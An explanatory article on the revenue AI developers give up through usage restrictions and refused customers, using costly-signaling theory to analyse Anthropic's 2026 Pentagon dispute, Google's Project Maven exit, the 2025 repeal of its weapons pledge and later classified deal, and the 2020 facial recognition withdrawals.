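# Revenue AI developers forgo through usage restrictions and refused customers

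## How refusing a sale costs money, and what the cost can show

AI developers train large AI models and sell access to them to businesses, governments and individuals. The large developers also publish usage policies, which set rules for what customers may do with the models, and some of those rules cost them sales. Since 2018, developers have barred surveillance and weapons uses, turned away police forces, and cut off companies controlled by adversary states. In some cases, a developer later dropped the rule and took the business.

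Forgone revenue is the sales a developer would have made without the restriction or refusal. Announcing principles costs a company nothing, but turning down a paying customer loses it revenue, so a refusal may give outsiders evidence of what the developer actually wants. The strength of this evidence depends on how much revenue the developer gave up and whether a company with no principles would have done the same.

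### Restrictions, refused customers and repeals

A usage restriction bars a kind of use for every customer. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for "all lawful purposes", with no further limits from Anthropic. Anthropic kept two restrictions, which *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes as its red lines. It barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which pick and fire on targets without a human decision.

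A refused customer is a buyer the developer will not serve, or stops serving, because of who the buyer is or what it wants to do. When the developer objects to the buyer itself, it loses all of that buyer's business, including unobjectionable work such as translation and spreadsheets. A usage restriction, in principle, costs the developer only the sales it would have made for the barred use, if there were any.

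A customer can make a cheap restriction expensive by walking away or retaliating, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* pointed out that, by all accounts, Anthropic was not objecting to any current military use of its models. Its two red lines therefore displaced few if any existing sales. The cost came from the Pentagon's reaction to having limits at all.

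A developer that repeals a restriction can compete for the business again. The repeal also gives outsiders more evidence about the company, but that evidence is ambiguous. The developer's conviction may have faded, or it may have stayed the same while the forgone revenue grew. A developer can sincerely hold a rule that costs $10 million a year and still abandon it when the cost reaches $1 billion.

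### From the headline figure to the net cost

News reports of a refusal usually give a dollar figure, which is usually too high. For government work, the figure tends to be the contract's ceiling, the most it can pay out. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a $200 million ceiling, according to ASIS's *Anthropic Refusal*, and was meant for prototyping. If an agency would have ordered only $40 million of work under such a ceiling, the developer forgoes $40 million. A ceiling can also understate the loss, since a successful prototype may lead to larger orders that the first contract never covered. Even the full $200 million was small for Anthropic. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, gives the company's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $4.7 billion, and at that rate $200 million is about four days of sales.

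Company totals need similar care. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve, and for a fast-growing company it far exceeds the money received. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion by four gives a run rate of $68 billion, but the company took in about $33 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Accounting choices can raise the totals further. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that Anthropic's stock-market filing books sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so revenue includes the share that the cloud company keeps.

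Revenue also differs from profit. Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter its revenue rose by almost half, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) traced the loss to $5 billion of computing power bought on short terms. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reported the swing from profit to loss.

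A developer running at an operating loss can still lose money by refusing a customer, because its overall costs include research and salaries, which stay the same when one buyer leaves. The amount it loses depends on the margin on the refused sale, which is the share of the price left after the cost of serving the customer. Outsiders can only estimate this margin. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, used data on computing costs to estimate Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44%. Sacra, another research firm, calculated that revenue was 2.08 times spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter and 1.72 times in the next, but warned that the ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

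The profit a developer loses by refusing a sale can be much smaller than the revenue it turns down, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a developer refuses $300 million of business at a 40% margin, it loses $120 million in profit. But a developer short of computing capacity can sell the capacity that customer would have used to someone else. If it resells 70% on the same terms, it loses only $90 million in revenue and $36 million in profit.

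Resale on this scale is realistic when demand exceeds supply. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described computing power as a possible bottleneck, because a developer without enough of it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. When such a developer turns one customer away, part of the effect is that it can serve the next one sooner. The refusal might even save money if the freed capacity replaces an expensive short-term purchase.

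The $36 million figure uses a 40% margin, which assumes that the developer avoids the other 60% in costs when it doesn't make the sale. But developers sign for computing power years ahead, and Anthropic alone has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of it. If the unsold 30% of the capacity sits idle and the developer must pay for it anyway, the loss is $90 million. If none of the capacity is resold and every cost is already committed, the loss is the full $300 million. The same refusal can therefore cost $36 million or $300 million, depending on facts about capacity that outsiders seldom see. In early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter, the loss was probably much closer to the low end.

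Besides lost profit, a refusal can bring political or legal penalties. For example, the US government can designate the developer a supply chain risk, a finding that it endangers national security, which shuts it out of some or all defense work. A refusal can also attract customers who like the stance or researchers who would rather work for a developer that takes it. The net cost is lost profit plus penalties, minus any gains, and it can easily be negative, meaning the developer comes out ahead by refusing.

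### When a price separates two kinds of developer

The idea that bearing a cost can convey information comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot observe ability might learn about it from an applicant's education. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education does not change anyone's productivity, but *y* units of it cost the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, counting both money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level *y\** of education, and 1 to everyone else.

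A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, and so skips education if the required level, *y\**, is above 1. A more productive worker gets 2 − *y\**/2 with education, which is better than 1 if *y\** is below 2. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is correct. Below 1, everyone gets the education, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups, and above 2, no one does. This sorting depends on what Spence called a "critical assumption", that the signal costs less for people who have the hidden quality.

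When Spence's model is applied to AI developers, the employer becomes whoever has to judge the company, such as a regulator, a customer or a job applicant, and education becomes the refused sale. The hidden quality is the developer's commitment to its rule. Refusing would cost a committed developer less than an uncommitted one, because it would see making the sale as a loss, and Spence explicitly counts psychic costs.

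Call the net cost *C*. Call *V* what the refusal is worth to the developer for its own sake, leaving out goodwill and recruits, since *C* already counts those. A developer refuses when *V* exceeds *C*. The refusal therefore separates a committed developer from an uncommitted one when

*V* (uncommitted) < *C* < *V* (committed).

Refusing a sale distinguishes a committed developer from an uncommitted one only if the net cost is more than refusing is worth to the uncommitted developer, but not more than it is worth to the committed one. Suppose refusing is worth $100 million to the committed developer and $10 million to the uncommitted one. At the example's net cost of $36 million, only the committed developer refuses. If refusing also brings in $50 million of new business from admirers, the net cost falls to minus $14 million, so both refuse and outsiders learn nothing. If refusing instead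 carries an expected penalty of $80 million, the net cost rises to $116 million and both take the sale, so an outsider who concludes that neither cared would be wrong about the committed developer.

Spence also observed that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of jobs and not for others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not another. Similarly, a company that gives up money to keep its models out of surveillance reveals something about its attitude to surveillance, but not about whether it tests its models properly before release.

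Unlike job applicants, who are in the market briefly and don't build up reputations for honest signaling, a large AI developer deals with the same governments, staff and press for years. A reputation for keeping its word is worth money to it whether or not it means what it says. Committed and uncommitted companies therefore both gain more from refusing a sale, which makes it harder to tell them apart by their refusals.

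### How far one refusal should move belief

Real developers don't divide as neatly as the model's two groups, because a committed company sometimes gives in and an uncommitted one sometimes refuses for other reasons. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, allows for these exceptions. It multiplies the earlier odds that a company is committed by the ratio of how often committed and uncommitted companies would produce the evidence.

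Suppose an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be committed or uncommitted. A committed developer would refuse a given sale 90% of the time, and an uncommitted one 30% of the time. Out of 100 developers of each kind, 90 committed ones and 30 uncommitted ones would refuse. Since 90 of those 120 are committed, a refusal raises the outsider's estimate that the developer is committed from 50% to 75%.

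Now suppose refusing is popular, so that uncommitted developers refuse 80% of the time instead of 30%. Of the 170 developers that refuse, 90 are committed, so belief that a refusing developer is committed rises only to 53%. The refusal looks the same from outside in both cases, and committed developers behave the same way. The belief differs only because uncommitted developers refuse more often when the net cost of refusing is lower.

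Two people can also agree on every fact about a refusal and reasonably disagree about the company, because they started with different estimates of how many developers are committed. In the 90-to-30 case, a skeptic who thinks only one developer in five is committed should, after a refusal, put the chance that this one is committed at 43%, which is still less than even.

Accepting a sale is also evidence about a company's commitment, and often stronger evidence than refusing one. If 90% of committed companies and 30% of uncommitted ones refuse, then 10 committed companies accept for every 70 uncommitted ones, and an acceptance lowers the estimated probability that a company is committed from 50% to 12.5%. If 80% of uncommitted companies refuse, the probability falls only to 33%, because fewer of the companies that accept are uncommitted.

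None of these percentages is observable, and "uncommitted" companies can refuse for different reasons. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) leaves open whether Anthropic refused the Pentagon out of institutional commitment, as commercial positioning, or to reach a negotiated compromise. A company that is bargaining expects to settle and pay little, so its refusal rate could be high even where the full penalty would be ruinous.

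### The cost expected at the time

A developer decides on the costs it foresees, so those are the costs that bear on its motives. To return to invented numbers, let a refusal lose $36 million of profit for certain and carry a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion penalty. The expected cost is $136 million. If the penalty arrives, the bill is $1,036 million; if it doesn't, the bill is $36 million. Either way the company showed a willingness to bear $136 million, and the luck that followed adds nothing to what outsiders know about its character. (A company that fears ruin might weigh the small chance more heavily than this, which would make the refusal more telling.)

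In the Pentagon case, defense officials had already threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk by 26 February 2026, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026) appeared. That threat belongs in the expected cost of refusing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 5 June a national security directive told US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Outsiders should count the directive toward the expected cost only to the extent that Anthropic could have foreseen something like it in February.

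It is harder to establish how seriously the company took the threat. Understanding AI argued at the time that a government unhappy with the rules should cancel the contract and switch to another provider. An executive who expected that response would have expected to lose at most $200 million. Expectations matter for gains too. A rush of new customers after a refusal makes the refusal look like marketing, but it counts against the company only if the company expected it.

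If a developer could end a penalty by giving way, continuing to refuse is a new decision each time, made with knowledge of the cost. It can therefore be better evidence than the original refusal, provided that giving way would still save the developer money.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Costs also differ in when they fall and what triggers them. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways that leaders can convince other governments they mean their threats. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by committing themselves in front of an audience that will punish them if they back down. A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever happens next, so it can only reveal what the leader already wanted, whereas tying hands changes what the leader will want to do later.

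In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two signaling mechanisms differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether it depends on later conduct. He added the two missing combinations. All four mechanisms have counterparts in the AI business.

| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Counterpart for an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
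| Sunk costs | At once | No | Profit on a sale it has already refused |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it falls on breaking the promise | Resignations and bad press after repealing a published rule |
| Installment costs | Later | No, in the pure case | Profit lost each year under a restriction it cannot lift |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: keeping the promise recovers some of it | Money spent on a product for buyers who want the restriction |

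A usage restriction is mostly the third kind, an installment cost, though not a pure example. The developer loses a little profit each quarter while the rule stands, and it can stop the losses at any time by rewriting its policy. Quek concludes that installments of this sort may need tied hands to support them. For developers, that means the firmness of a restriction depends on how much trouble repealing it would cause.

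Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They gave AI examples of each of its four mechanisms. Public commitments to test models are a way of tying hands, for instance, and investment in more interpretable models is a reducible cost. One of their three case studies, on companies releasing language models, compares OpenAI's publication of a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay as an installment cost because Anthropic absorbed possible future revenue losses, and they judged that it made the company's safety commitments more credible.

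The report credits Anthropic with wanting to promote industry norms rather than recover its losses through market share, but the delayed release was supposed to establish that motive. Inferring it from the delay alone would require an estimate of the profit lost and some reason to think a purely commercial company in Anthropic's position would have released sooner. The report also cautions that commercial actors may see the costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional.

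### Does the theory hold up?

Most tests of costly signaling come from international relations, and the results are mixed. In Quek's experiments, signals sent through sunk costs, tied hands or installments were more credible than free ones only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when small. If people judge companies the same way, a ban on something no customer wanted to buy should persuade nobody. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's mechanisms, tied hands and sunk costs, shaped their judgments of resolve. But in Quek's earlier experiments, reported in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), participants assigned high resolve sank costs more often, as the theory predicts. The receivers did not back down as the senders had expected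 them to, so a company's refusal can also be informative without influencing its audience.

A more basic objection is that real actors rarely behave this way. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviewed the standard examples in the literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) argues that states also avoid Fearon's other signal, tying their hands, because they value flexibility. Both works concern states, but Reiter's point fits developers well, since they write their own usage policies and keep the power to change them.

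Evidence on promises that cost AI companies little money supports the same conclusion. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government. On securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, the average score was 23%, and ten of the 16 scored zero. Companies keep some security work private, so a zero may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Signing the pledges lost the companies no sales, and there were only weak ways to check whether they kept them, so the scores are little evidence of how companies treat promises that cost them money from the first day.

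Even a real cost may fail to separate the committed type from the uncommitted one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs would be a poor signal there, because an aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, and so will accept the same costs and wait. In the terms used above, the uncommitted type gains more from refusing than the committed type does. Similarly, a developer might give up a modest contract now to earn trust it plans to exploit later, for example to get lighter regulation. The stakes of a usage policy are much smaller than in Patell and Guest's case, so the problem should be milder, but a refusal that comes just before a company needs a political favor deserves some suspicion.

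They also point out that the standard models hold the sender's type fixed, whereas decision-makers leave or change their minds. Companies are at least as changeable, and the cost of keeping a promise also changes. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital-rights group, argued in discussing voluntary transparency pledges that models may earn more as they become more capable, so any promise that forces a company to delay a release would cost it more. A usage restriction likewise costs more when the market it rules out grows. A developer that turned down $10 million in its early years has shown only that its leaders at the time would refuse that amount.

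## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Google's best-known refusal came in June 2018, when it decided to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Its contract was worth about $10 million a year. The following week Google published a list of weapons and surveillance uses it would not pursue. It deleted the list in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

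### What Project Maven was worth

By 2017 the US military was recording more drone video than its analysts could handle. That April, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). In it, he asked for software that would detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts to them, starting with the campaign against the Islamic State. According to the department, the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

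Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the public learned of its role only in March 2018. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told uneasy staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million. But in internal emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, of Google's defense sales team, had told colleagues that Google would get $15 million over 18 months from a deal worth $25 million to $30 million in total. She told them to expect that, as the program grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year".

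The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, and later described it as the potential size of an annual contract (The Intercept, 2019). It was more likely the Pentagon's planned budget for the entire program. The Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $221.2 million for Maven's research and development in fiscal 2020, and listed another $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for procurement, for a total of about $250 million (*Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*, 2019). The match could be a coincidence, since Black wrote 17 months before the request, but "spend is budgeted" would also be an odd way to describe Google's own sales.

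If so, Google's forgone revenue was much smaller than the usual figure. Google's $15 million was 50% to 60% of the first deal. The same share of $250 million would be $125 million to $150 million, but that estimate is high because by 2020 Maven also covered captured documents, acoustic intelligence and other work that Google might never have done. The Pentagon also planned to cut Maven's funding to about $50 million a year after 2020, which would have made Google's share $25 million to $30 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018, so it took in roughly $15 million, the value of Google's first Maven contract, every hour.

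But Maven was worth more to Google's sales team than the contract price. Black described it as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to commercial cloud computing, where the big contracts were. The Pentagon was also fast-tracking the security certification of Google's cloud, which Black called "priceless".

Thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract, asking Google to renounce "warfare technology" and writing that the work put the company's reputation at risk. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to attendees' accounts in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). In a statement the following week, Google promised to honor the existing contract, which ran until March 2019, and to seek no follow-on work.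 It therefore kept the revenue already under contract and gave up only possible revenue from later work.

### What the 2018 principles barred

Google published its AI Principles the same day as that statement. Most of the document sets out general aims such as safety and privacy, but one section lists four kinds of AI that the company would not "design or deploy":

- Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
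- Weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
- Surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms", whether it collects the information or only makes use of it.
- AI built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or with generally accepted international law.

The pledge covered less than the "warfare technology" that the petitioners wanted Google to give up. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The pledge also allowed surveillance within accepted norms, but Google did not say whose norms it meant or who would judge whether surveillance met them.

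The list may not have barred Maven itself. Software that labels a vehicle in a video is not a weapon, so the question is whether it "directly facilitates" injury. Google maintained that it had supplied only low-resolution object identification, intended to save lives. The staff had a stronger case that Maven did facilitate injury than this description suggests, because in the 2019 budget request defense officials listed increased "lethality", through faster and better decisions, among the program's performance measures. A lawyer could still have defended Maven under the principles, but Google gave up the follow-on work anyway. In this one case, it did more than its own rule clearly required.

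Under the principles, Google's reviewers also had to consider whether the company was providing general-purpose tools or building something for a particular customer. That distinction remained after Google dropped the list, and much of Google's later military business depends on it.

### JEDI and the missing certifications

On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google dropped out of the competition for a far larger contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure cloud, or JEDI. The winner would move huge amounts of Pentagon data onto its commercial cloud. South China Morning Post's *Google drops out of Pentagon’s US$10 billion cloud competition* put the contract's value at up to $10 billion over as long as ten years, an average of at most $1 billion a year over the full term.

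Google said it "couldn't be assured" that JEDI would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not hold. The missing certifications alone would probably have been enough to defeat a bid. NDTV reported that Google had provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances and Amazon was the favorite to win. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft, Amazon to Split Contract as $10 Billion Deal Canceled* later grouped Google with Oracle and IBM as companies that had lacked either the scale or the certifications for JEDI.

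Google could therefore have expected to win very little of the $10 billion. Even a 5% chance of winning, which seems high for a bidder without the required clearances, would have been worth $50 million a year in expected revenue if the Pentagon had spent up to the ceiling. The Pentagon abandoned JEDI in 2021, before anyone had earned close to the full amount, and replaced it with a contract for several vendors, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Google won a share of JWCC, which has a $9 billion ceiling, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

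A Google spokesman said at the time that the company would have bid for "portions" of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed more than one supplier, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. Google could have taken this position and still been sincere about its principles, because a sole supplier must host whatever the military brings to it, including weapons work, whereas one supplier among several can bid for the payroll system and leave the targeting to someone else. But a company with weak certifications would also have dropped out, so the withdrawal is very poor evidence of whether Google acted on its principles or because of its certifications.

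Leaving Maven may also have contributed to part of the loss. If the Pentagon had been speeding up Google's certification because Google was helping with drones, leaving the program might have slowed the certification. But Google already trailed its rivals in March 2018, before it decided to leave.

### The accusations about China, and the argument over leaving

In late September 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, secretly visited the Pentagon to repair relations, Data Center Dynamics reported. Google was also planning a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, and had opened an AI research center in Beijing the year before. Critics could therefore say that Google objected on principle to working with the American military but not with the Chinese government.

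Senior officials soon said something similar. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that Google's work in China was indirectly benefiting the Chinese military. President Trump wrote on Twitter that Google was helping China and its military but not the United States. He met Pichai later that month and said the meeting had gone well. In July the investor Peter Thiel called for the FBI and CIA to investigate Google. Thiel co-founded Palantir, a defense contractor that competes for this kind of work. Google denied working with the Chinese military, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and Trump had looked into the matter and found nothing that concerned them.

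These accusations embarrassed Google and took up its executives' time, but they don't seem to have lost it any particular contract, and the company later got its part of JWCC. In June 2018, however, Google's leaders could foresee some anger in Washington but not how far it would go, so they had reason to expect more political damage than the company eventually suffered.

The more serious criticism of Google was about Maven itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the military had already used the technology successfully against the Islamic State and that its intelligence analysts praised it. An analyst with better software should miss fewer threats and be less likely to mistake a farm truck for a military one, so a person who cares about civilian deaths could reasonably want the best engineers working on it. The program also continued after Google left. Palantir and other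 contractors took over the work, as Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* recounts, and Anthropic was among them until its break with the Pentagon. On this view, Google gave up its influence over how the military used the technology and gained only a reduction in employee protest.

The staff could answer that they were responsible for what they built, whatever Palantir did. They also had reason to doubt that Maven would stay as modest as their managers described it. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept shows that the Google team was already considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond detection, classification and limited tracking. In its 2019 budget request, the Pentagon planned to move the algorithms onto the drones and other sensor platforms as the algorithms improved. Judging by those plans, the staff seem to have been right about where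 the program was going, and their critics seem to have been right that it would get there without Google.

### The repeal of February 2025

The list was already weaker in practice than on paper by the time Google deleted it. In 2021, four years before the deletion, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that the contract barred both companies from shutting off their services or denying them to particular government entities. Google has said that it does not aim the work at secret or highly sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence services. But by accepting those terms, Google gave up its main means of enforcing usage restrictions on the agencies it served.

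On 4 February 2025, a little over a year after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use, Google replaced its principles with a shorter set that listed no prohibited uses. In it, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

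James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, gave their reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that companies could now rely on frameworks governments and standards bodies had written on their own. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

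Of these reasons, only national security bears directly on weapons. A company can't foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, but the 2018 list was about technology whose principal purpose was injury, and Google can tell when it is building that. The argument from frameworks is even weaker, unless those frameworks forbid what Google had forbidden. The national security argument is a serious one, because if the alternative to American military AI is Chinese military AI, keeping one of the most capable American developers out of the field has a disadvantage that nobody at Google had to think about much in 2018. But it supports changing the weapons clause much more clearly than it supports dropping the clause on surveillance that violates international norms.

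Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google had replaced explicit prohibitions with a promise that its products would "align with" human rights, without explaining how. An outsider could try to check a product against the old list, but it is hard to think of a contract that would clearly break the new text, because Google itself judges whether its oversight is appropriate and whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

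### Gemini at the Pentagon

Google quickly returned to defense work. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers AI models to service members and civilian staff for unclassified work. The newsletter Memorandum reported that Google's Gemini for Government had powered the platform since its launch. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months, but the platform has several suppliers, so the figure doesn't measure Google's business.

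Google still turned down one piece of military work during this period. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice, although its entry had been among the successful submissions. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The $100 million was for the whole challenge, so Google's expected winnings were less than that.

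The classified agreement came two months later. By then the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing "all lawful purposes" terms, and OpenAI and xAI had accepted them. More than 580 Google employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, wrote to Pichai asking the company to refuse. They argued that Google can't monitor how anyone uses its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet, and would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances. News of the letter broke on 27 April. Google signed at 4 p.m. that day by amending its existing contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with eight companies, including Google.

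Google's contract mentions both uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. According to the wording quoted by Transformer, the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, whereas "shall not" would. The contract also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Bullock also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard in the model that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

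Bullock told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's lacked even this. (OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so terms elsewhere in it may undo the guarantee.)

In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google defended the deal by saying it was proud to belong to a broad group of AI labs and cloud companies supporting national security. Nolan described a stronger defense, which was that every major competitor except Anthropic had accepted similar language and that refusing it could bring serious legal and business risks. The Pentagon could also get similar general-purpose models from several other companies by the end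 of that week, so a refusal would not have protected anyone from surveillance.

Several employees left over the Pentagon contract, but their departures did not change it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* explains the July resignation of Alex Turner, a research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. According to Turner, senior managers had insisted beforehand that Google would not cave, and Hassabis insisted afterwards that its AI principles "haven't changed". *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer working on electricity grids, stopped work the day after Google announced the deal and formally resigned in October. Liguori then criticized the company publicly despite a lifetime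 non-disparagement agreement, and in November Google told its UK staff that it would not enforce that clause against people who had left.

Google does not publish its defense revenue. The 2025 Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million, an amount Alphabet took in as revenue about every 13 hours in 2018. The immediate sales can't have mattered much to the decision. The prospect of larger contracts, or of being treated as Anthropic was, probably mattered more.

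### What the reversal showed about Google

Keeping Maven became expensive for Google in 2018. Suppose that replacing a specialist engineer cost $500,000, an invented but reasonable figure. A dozen resignations would cost $6 million, and 200 would cost $100 million, which is more profit than Maven could plausibly have earned for years. Even a company with no views about drone warfare would have dropped the contract. In Spence's model, the net cost of refusing was probably negative, so the refusal reveals little about what Google's executives believed and much more about how prepared its employees were to leave and how much the company needed them.

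Publishing the principles was a somewhat better signal, because Google could have let the contract lapse quietly but instead made a promise that critics could later hold against it. But the strength of that promise depended on how much trouble repealing it would cause, and most of that trouble came from Google's own staff, whose leverage shrank. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the revolt. In 2024 the company fired more than two dozen people who had protested against Nimbus. About 4,000 employees signed the Maven petition, while the 2026 letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, though the company had grown a great deal in between.

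Over the same seven years the military market for AI grew, so Google had to forgo more potential revenue to keep the restriction. It repealed the restriction after breaking it had also come to carry fewer consequences, as an uncommitted company would. A committed company whose leaders had sincerely changed their minds about China would have done the same, so outsiders can't tell from the repeal alone which kind of company Google was. The repeal does show that any commitment Google had wasn't strong enough to outlast both changes in incentives.

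The classified agreement is less damning than it looks, because even a company committed to its pledge might have signed for fear of a designation like Anthropic's. But that fear doesn't explain why Google accepted terms that look weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked for more and escaped punishment, so Google could probably have asked for more too.

The drone swarm withdrawal is the best evidence on the other side. By then Google had no published rule against the work, and it got no public credit for leaving because the news came out only in April. Someone inside the company was apparently still willing to turn down military money on ethical grounds. The Next Web interpreted the decision as a line between selling general-purpose AI and building specific weapons, but noted that this line may mean little on classified networks. Although Google can decline to build the swarm's controls, it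 has agreed not to veto the Pentagon's lawful uses of Gemini.

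## Surveillance customers refused by IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's 2018 pledge had one clause on surveillance, which the company dropped in 2025 with the rest of the list. Other developers have turned down surveillance business more directly. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped or limited sales of facial recognition. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off services that an Israeli intelligence unit had reportedly used to store Palestinians' phone calls. The same month, news outlets reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors use Claude for domestic surveillance for US law enforcement. The revenue at stake ranged from a few dollars a month to perhaps tens of millions a year.

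### The facial recognition withdrawals of June 2020

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, protests spread across the United States, and activists warned that the software could lead to unjust arrests at the demonstrations.

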